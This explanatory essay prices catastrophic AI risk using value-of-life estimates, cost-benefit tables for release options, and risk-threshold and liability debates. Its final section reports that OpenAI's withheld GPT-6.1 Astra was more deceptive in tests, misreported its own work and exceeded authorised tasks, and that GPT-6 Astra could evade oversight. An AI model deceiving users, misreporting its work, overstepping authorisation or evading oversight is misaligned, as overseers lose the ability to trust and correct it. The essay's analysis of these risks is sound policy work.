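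Scientists have chosen such limits casually before. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world had been above 3 in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, thought Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large. The world's population was about 2.3 billion, so Compton's limit allowed for about 7,000 expected deaths.

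Kent proposes a much stricter standard, arguing that to be consistent with policy on radiation hazards, the risk of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in a million billion per year, even if future generations count for nothing. With the OECD's worldwide VSL of $2.7 million, an experiment worth $100 million a year would pass a cost-benefit test at a yearly risk of up to about 6 in a billion, some six million times Kent's limit. His standard therefore sets a ceiling on risk without weighing the risk against benefits.

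The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner has proposed using a lower value per life for very small risks. People often ignore dangers they consider too unlikely to matter, which supports his proposal, but the standard theory gives no reason for a discount. In Hammitt's results, the amount a person would pay per unit of risk rises towards the full VSL as the change in risk gets smaller, because a small payment hardly makes her poorer.

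Surveys don't clearly support a discount either. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) cites an analysis of 405 studies in which fewer than 20% found that people would pay more for a larger cut in risk. Someone who would pay the same $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 or a risk of 1 in 100,000 seems to value a statistical life at $500,000 in the first case and $5 million in the second, the opposite of Posner's discount. More likely, she doesn't grasp the difference between the two risks. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues therefore suggest asking people about larger risks, which are easier to understand, and correcting the answers for income and baseline risk. So far they have tested this only on simulated data.

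Like a limit on each release, a discount for very small risks would reward developers for splitting one risk across many releases. Suppose regulators valued lives at a tenth of the usual amount whenever the risk was below 1 in a million. A single release adding 1 in 10,000 would cost $1,000 per resident, but a thousand updates adding 1 in 10 million each would cost only $100 in total, though expected deaths would be almost the same. If a very small probability seems doubtful, it is better to correct the probability than to change the value of a life. The hypothetical release wouldn't qualify for the discount anyway, because 1 in 10,000 is an ordinary size of risk in VSL calculations.

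Courts have not resolved how to treat such dangers. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, examines lawsuits that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider for fear it would create a black hole. He argues that the usual test for a temporary ban does not work when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. No court had ruled on whether the danger was real, partly because of disputes over jurisdiction. Johnson adds that every potential expert witness has a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in survival. Kent recommends that societies agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate.

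## From a value to a decision on release

Avoiding the risk from the hypothetical release is worth $340 billion, so the release is better than no release only if its benefits are worth more than that. But a developer can usually also offer the system to fewer users, add safeguards, or spend a few more months on safety work. The best of all these options is the one whose benefits most exceed the price of the risk it adds.

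### Comparing the options

Suppose the release would benefit the country by $50 billion every three months for two years, until a successor replaced it. These benefits include only gains beyond those from systems people could use anyway, and the added risk likewise includes only danger beyond what those systems pose. The table gives invented figures for how each option would change the benefits and the risk.

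| Option | Benefit | Added risk | Price of the risk | Benefit minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $400 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $60 billion |
| Release to fewer users | $150 billion | 0.2 in 10,000 | $68 billion | $82 billion |
| Add safeguards and release now | $380 billion | 0.6 in 10,000 | $204 billion | $176 billion |
| Delay three months | $350 billion | 0.5 in 10,000 | $170 billion | $180 billion |
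| Delay three months and add safeguards | $330 billion | 0.3 in 10,000 | $102 billion | $228 billion |
| Withhold | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Releasing now passes the usual cost-benefit test, but it is worth $168 billion less than waiting three months and adding safeguards. An analyst who compares releasing now only with not releasing will miss this difference.

The three-month delay is justified because it halves the added risk, which saves $170 billion, and gives up only $50 billion in benefits. Immediate release would be better only if the system provided more than $170 billion in benefits every three months, or about 2.4% of the country's output in that time. If the full release were worth less than about $139 billion over the two years, withholding it would be better than any other option in the table.

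How much each option reduces the risk depends on where the danger comes from. Limiting access works well against misuse if the developer can tell which users to trust, but less well against a system that might act on its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a system in use, which grows every month it is used, from the danger of building a more capable one. Delaying release avoids the monthly danger only if the developer's own staff also stop using the system, and it can't undo the danger already incurred by building it.

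### The break-even risk

A developer can also start from the benefits and work out how much risk they would justify:

break-even added risk = net benefit / (population × VSL).

A release worth $10 billion breaks even at an added risk of $10 billion divided by $3.4 quadrillion, or about 3 in a million. The hypothetical release adds 34 times as much risk, so it would need much larger benefits to break even. A release worth $100 billion breaks even at about 29 in a million, and one worth $1 trillion at about 3 in 10,000.

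The rule is useful because a developer only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the break-even level, not its exact size. The next table shows how much each uncertain input changes the price of the hypothetical release when the others stay the same.

| Input | Range | Price of the release | Highest price / lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk | 0.2 to 5 in 10,000 | $68 billion to $1.7 trillion | 25 |
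| Measure of value | WTP, or WTA three times as high | $340 billion to $1 trillion | 3 |
| VSL | $8.5 million to $14.2 million | $289 billion to $483 billion | 1.7 |
| The four baseline cases, at 20% | $800 to $1,250 per resident | $272 billion to $425 billion | 1.6 |
| The four baseline cases, at 1% | $990 to $1,010 per resident | $337 billion to $343 billion | 1.02 |

The added risk is the largest source of uncertainty in the price, so a developer with money to spend on better information should spend it on testing the system rather than on refining the VSL or the baseline. But better information matters only if it could change the decision. If the release is worth $10 billion, it fails even at the lowest price in the table, which is nearly seven times that amount. If it is worth $400 billion, most of these uncertainties could change whether it passes.

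The baseline adjustment is easy to count twice. The $1,250 price already allows for the chance that nobody lives to enjoy the benefits of the release, so an analyst who uses it shouldn't also reduce those benefits. The alternative is to keep the $1,000 price and reduce the benefits by 20%.

The table leaves out future generations. Counting them could raise the price more than tenfold if a release threatened everyone on Earth, and would make a persistent baseline risk matter much more.

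### Benefits measured in lives

Some of the benefits of AI may be longer lives rather than more money. If 1% of the country's residents die each year, a release that prevented one in a hundred of those 3.4 million deaths for one year would prevent 34,000 deaths, as many as the release is expected to cause. However, most people who die of ordinary causes are old, so preventing one of their deaths would usually add fewer years of life than preventing a death in the catastrophe.

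A release might also protect people from other catastrophes, for example by helping to detect a new disease early. At a baseline of 20%, a system that reduced those other risks by one two-thousandth would offset the risk it adds. At a baseline of 1%, it would have to reduce them by one hundredth. A high baseline therefore makes a protective system much easier to justify, even though it barely changes the value placed on the risk the system adds.

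In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for what AI might provide. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but might kill everyone. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the risk from using AI for another year is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% AI adds, so people should stop using it immediately.

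If the yearly risk is 1%, the cost starts at 6% and people should continue. As they get richer, another dollar means less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and humanity runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it takes only 4.5 years, and the total risk of extinction is 4%.

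In a richer version of the model, humanity takes the whole risk at once. If it survives, the economy grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, and AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and Jones's other assumptions, the value of the future is proportional to

7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g),

where m is the death rate and g is the growth rate. This comes to 325 without AI, 341.7 with faster growth alone, and 458 with faster growth and fewer deaths. The largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% in the case of faster growth alone and 1 − 325/458 = 29% if AI also halves the death rate.

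Longer lives make so much difference because people get less and less from extra consumption, whereas a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction. Jones has no other catastrophes in this model, but a continuing background risk would work like a higher death rate. Adding one gives these limits:

| Continuing risk from other catastrophes | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves ordinary mortality | AI also ends the other catastrophic risk |
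|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 29% | 29% |
| 20% per century | 5.1% | 27% | 36% |
| 20% per decade | 5.7% | 17% | 67% |

A high baseline risk makes medical progress a weaker reason to deploy AI despite the risk it adds, because people cured of disease may die in another catastrophe. It makes deployment much more attractive if AI would remove the other dangers. But much of the baseline risk may come from AI itself, and in that case building more AI is unlikely to remove it.

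Jones does not model safety spending or the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. His limits also apply to a single decision about AI as a whole, so a developer can't use 29% as the limit for one release. The developer has to ask what growth and which cures would come sooner because of this release.

### What delay costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks the same question about AI far more capable than humans, but counts only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure diseases and stop ageing. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

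He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that without ageing they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

At the 97% limit, everyone almost certainly dies now in exchange for a small chance of living for many centuries. Most people would refuse well before that point, because they care more about the next 40 years than about 40 years in the distant future. Bostrom discusses such preferences in later versions of the model. The simple version also compares building AI now with never building it, while the usual proposal is to wait before building it.

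If waiting makes AI safer, whether to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose people die at a steady 2.5% a year, which gives them 40 years on average, and that life after a successful launch is so long that the years before it hardly count. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as each year raises the chance of a successful launch by more than 2.5% of its current level. If the risk of failure is 20%, it must fall by more than two percentage points a year. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. He often favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

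Halving the risk from the hypothetical release avoids 17,000 expected deaths. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about that many residents die every 18 hours. If delaying the release by three months postponed the end of ageing by more than 18 hours, then by this reasoning people alive today would lose more from the delay than they gained in safety.

But it might not postpone those treatments at all. Researchers could use a rival's system, or the trials that every new treatment needs might take just as long either way. A developer that lowers its estimate of the risk it adds because attackers could use a rival's system should lower its estimate of the medical benefits for the same reason.

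*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a 2024 post by Houlden, adds pauses to Jones's model. Its later correction shows how fragile such results can be. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which had failed to find the best answer in every case. The corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

Counting future generations reverses the priorities. Bostrom (2003) calculated that, for someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His newer paper deliberately sets that view aside. The results differ because a delay deprives people alive today of their only chance of a longer life, but takes up only a small part of humanity's very long future.

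### Waiting to learn whether a system is safe

A delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the system any safer, because the developer may learn whether the system is dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the hypothetical system has a flaw, and that a flawed system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Releasing the system therefore adds an average risk of 1 in 10,000. If three months of testing would find the flaw half the time, and the developer would then withhold the system, testing halves the added risk and saves $170 billion. Testing saves nothing if the developer would release the system whatever the tests found.

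In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) build a model of this kind for a whole economy. A new technology grows faster than the old one, but it may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. The government should therefore let industries adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

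In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, and half the industries using it couldn't switch back. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so losing a few years of benefits at the start matters less.

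This model doesn't justify a three-month pause by itself. With the same assumptions, three months without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to only 19.8%, and ten years lower it only to 13%. To be justified, a short delay therefore has to include active testing, because people learn too slowly by watching. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, which would favour a limited release over complete withholding.

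A limited release is more useful as a test if the developer can reverse it. A company that runs a system on its own computers can switch it off after a warning sign, but it can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download. Being able to reverse a release helps little if no warning comes before the catastrophe.

Acemoglu and Lensman favour much longer delays than Bostrom partly because they treat the harm from waiting as lost output. An economy that adopts a technology late can still use it for centuries, but a cure that arrives a year late can't help the people who died that year. So the case for waiting is weaker when a release would save more lives that nothing else could save.

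### Fixed limits and reasonable precautions

Many safety regulators set a limit on risk instead of weighing each risk against its benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The hypothetical release would be exactly at the 1 in 10,000 limit if all its danger fell within one year.

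But the nuclear limit concerns the risk to one person, and the release could kill everyone at once. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter limit as an illustration. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In the paper's sample case, the developer must show that the yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million. The hypothetical release would exceed that limit a thousandfold.

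A fixed limit is harder to manipulate than a cost-benefit calculation, in which a developer can justify almost any risk by predicting large enough benefits. But it can block a very useful release while allowing a useless one. In the hypothetical country, a risk of 1 in 10 million is priced at $340 million. A limit set at that risk would block a system worth $10 billion whose risk was slightly above it, and allow one worth $1 million whose risk was slightly below.

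Koessler and colleagues don't think estimates of AI risk are reliable enough for companies to base release decisions on such limits alone. They recommend that companies use the limits mainly to decide which AI abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, should trigger stronger safeguards. They also warn that strict limits would reward companies for producing low estimates.

If the baseline risk is already above the limit, the decision depends on whether the limit covers total risk or added risk. A limit of 1 in a million on the total risk of catastrophe would forbid every release at a baseline of 1% or 20%, even releasing a system that lowered the total from 20% to 19%. A limit on added risk avoids this and works the same way at both baselines, but it allows many small additions to accumulate.

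Another common rule requires companies to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable. British safety law generally requires a company to adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If the developer of the hypothetical system could halve the risk, ordinary pricing would justify spending up to $170 billion to do so. If a regulator considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it was more than three times the benefit, the developer would have to spend up to $510 billion.

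This rule still works when the baseline risk is high, because the developer can reduce the risk from its own system whatever others do. But it doesn't settle whether to release the system, since a risk can be as low as practicable and still be too high. Pricing the risk settles that question and also lets a regulator compare refusing one release with other ways to reduce the same danger. That comparison matters when most of the danger comes from elsewhere.

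When the baseline is very high, a limit can seem strict and still allow an enormous risk. Gan examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit each leading company to a risk such as 1% per month, as judged by independent assessors. In the hypothetical country, a 1% risk would mean 3.4 million expected deaths a month, a hundred times as many as the release adds. The limit is strict only compared with the group's worked example, in which developing AI at full speed gives a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of it.

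Gan asks whether a company could keep to such a limit and also keep a promise to delay AI by no more than a year. In his scenario, the danger without safety research would be about 57 times the permitted level by the end of development. At the productivity he assumes, reducing it to the permitted level would take at least 17 months, even if the company used all its computing power for safety research. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay would give the company 30 months, and it could keep both commitments. If safety research were less than about 57% as productive as he assumes, the company would have to break one of them.

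In one of Gan's policies, the company does safety research first and then follows the original development path with its larger supply of computers. At the lowest productivity at which this policy can keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so these figures show how the limits interact but are not forecasts.

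### Why a company's answer differs from society's

A company that follows its own financial interest will usually put a much lower price on the risk. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical system has assets of $1 trillion. Even if a court survived the catastrophe and seized everything, the company could lose no more than that. A risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore costs it at most $100 million on average, compared with $340 billion for society. The company would gain financially from any release that earned more than $100 million in profit.

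The people who run the company would die too, but this hardly changes the calculation. If the company has 10,000 owners and employees who value their own safety as much as everyone else does, the risk to them has a price of only $10 million. The difference between the company's price and society's comes almost entirely from the danger to outsiders. Many owners and employees do care about outsiders, but a company that acts on this gives up profit that its rivals can take.

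Liability law narrows the gap for smaller harms. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a court blamed a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio, although tugs commonly lacked one. A radio would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse weak safeguards by saying its competitors' were just as weak.

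For larger disasters, there may not be enough money to pay the victims. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear power, where a 1957 US law limits the industry's liability to the insurance available. The limit helps victims receive quick payment, but a disaster can do far more damage than the insurance covers.

Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider charging companies before any harm occurs. The charge would equal the expected damage that a company ignores, which for the hypothetical release is nearly the whole $340 billion. Few companies could pay that much, so the charge would work like a ban unless the benefits were enormous. It would also require an official estimate of the added risk, and the developer would have a multibillion-dollar incentive to get that estimate as low as possible.

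A single charge for all uses wouldn't necessarily lead operators to adopt the safest uses first, because the uses most dangerous to society may do their operators little harm. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could damage democracy while making money for social media companies. They find that a government can do better than an unregulated market by allowing low-risk uses immediately and postponing the most dangerous ones.

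Competition also makes delay more expensive for a company than for society. Suppose a three-month delay costs the developer $5 billion in profit, but $4 billion of that goes to rivals whose customers get almost the same service. Society loses the remaining $1 billion, plus whatever those customers miss by not having the better system. The developer still has reason to count the full $5 billion as a loss.

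A long delay can be dangerous if it lets a less careful rival take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that, if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, but its model assumes a 12-month catch-up time, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate. A three-month delay would be well within a year, although the gap between two companies in the same country may be much shorter.

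Companies can also be too cautious. Customers often gain more from a useful system than they pay for it, and the developer doesn't receive the difference. Gans (2024) warns that regulation, or even the prospect of it, could delay useful AI. He cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended. For a system with little catastrophic risk, too much caution may be a larger problem than too little. For the hypothetical release, the customer benefits the developer ignores would have to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to offset the harm it also ignores.

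### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished system it had planned to release the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the system was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involved a trade-off, and that the system didn't quite meet the company's standard.

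The decision to cancel the release meant withholding a system that, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help, and less likely to stop when it met an obstacle. OpenAI also announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has presented new products.

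OpenAI didn't publish a probability of catastrophe for the release or a money value for the risk, so nobody can work out from its decision how highly it values a life. It may not have been thinking about mass death. Customers don't want a system that misleads them about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the system even if it posed no danger to life.

OpenAI's decision looks more like applying a fixed standard than valuing a risk. OpenAI compared the system's behaviour with a required level and with its predecessor's. The comparison doesn't require estimating the chance of catastrophe, which is an advantage when that estimate could be wrong by a factor of five. But it doesn't show whether the safety improvement was worth the benefits users lost.

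Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* also reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. A cost-benefit analysis would start from this fact, because users who couldn't have GPT-6.1 Astra could still use GPT-6 Astra. Withholding the new system therefore deprived them only of the difference between the two, and only until a better one arrived. If that difference was worth $10 billion to a country of 340 million people, the break-even added risk would again be about 3 in a million. The real figures are unknown.

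The same comparison applies to the risk. OpenAI had already warned that GPT-6 Astra could evade human oversight in some situations. Withholding its successor left that danger in place and avoided only the extra danger from a system that was more capable and stayed within its instructions less reliably.

OpenAI chose to withhold the system rather than delay it, and gave no new release date. It said it would concentrate on making future systems safer, and it expects those systems to be even more capable. If the safety work carries over to them, it could be worth much more than repairing one model that would soon be out of date. But OpenAI will face a harder version of the same decision if the new systems' greater abilities add danger faster than the safety work removes it.

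A week earlier, OpenAI had also announced a temporary halt to training its best models on tasks that involve external tools, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The halt addresses dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in. For such dangers, the developer has to choose whether to go ahead with, delay or forgo the training itself, before there is a product whose benefits anyone can measure.
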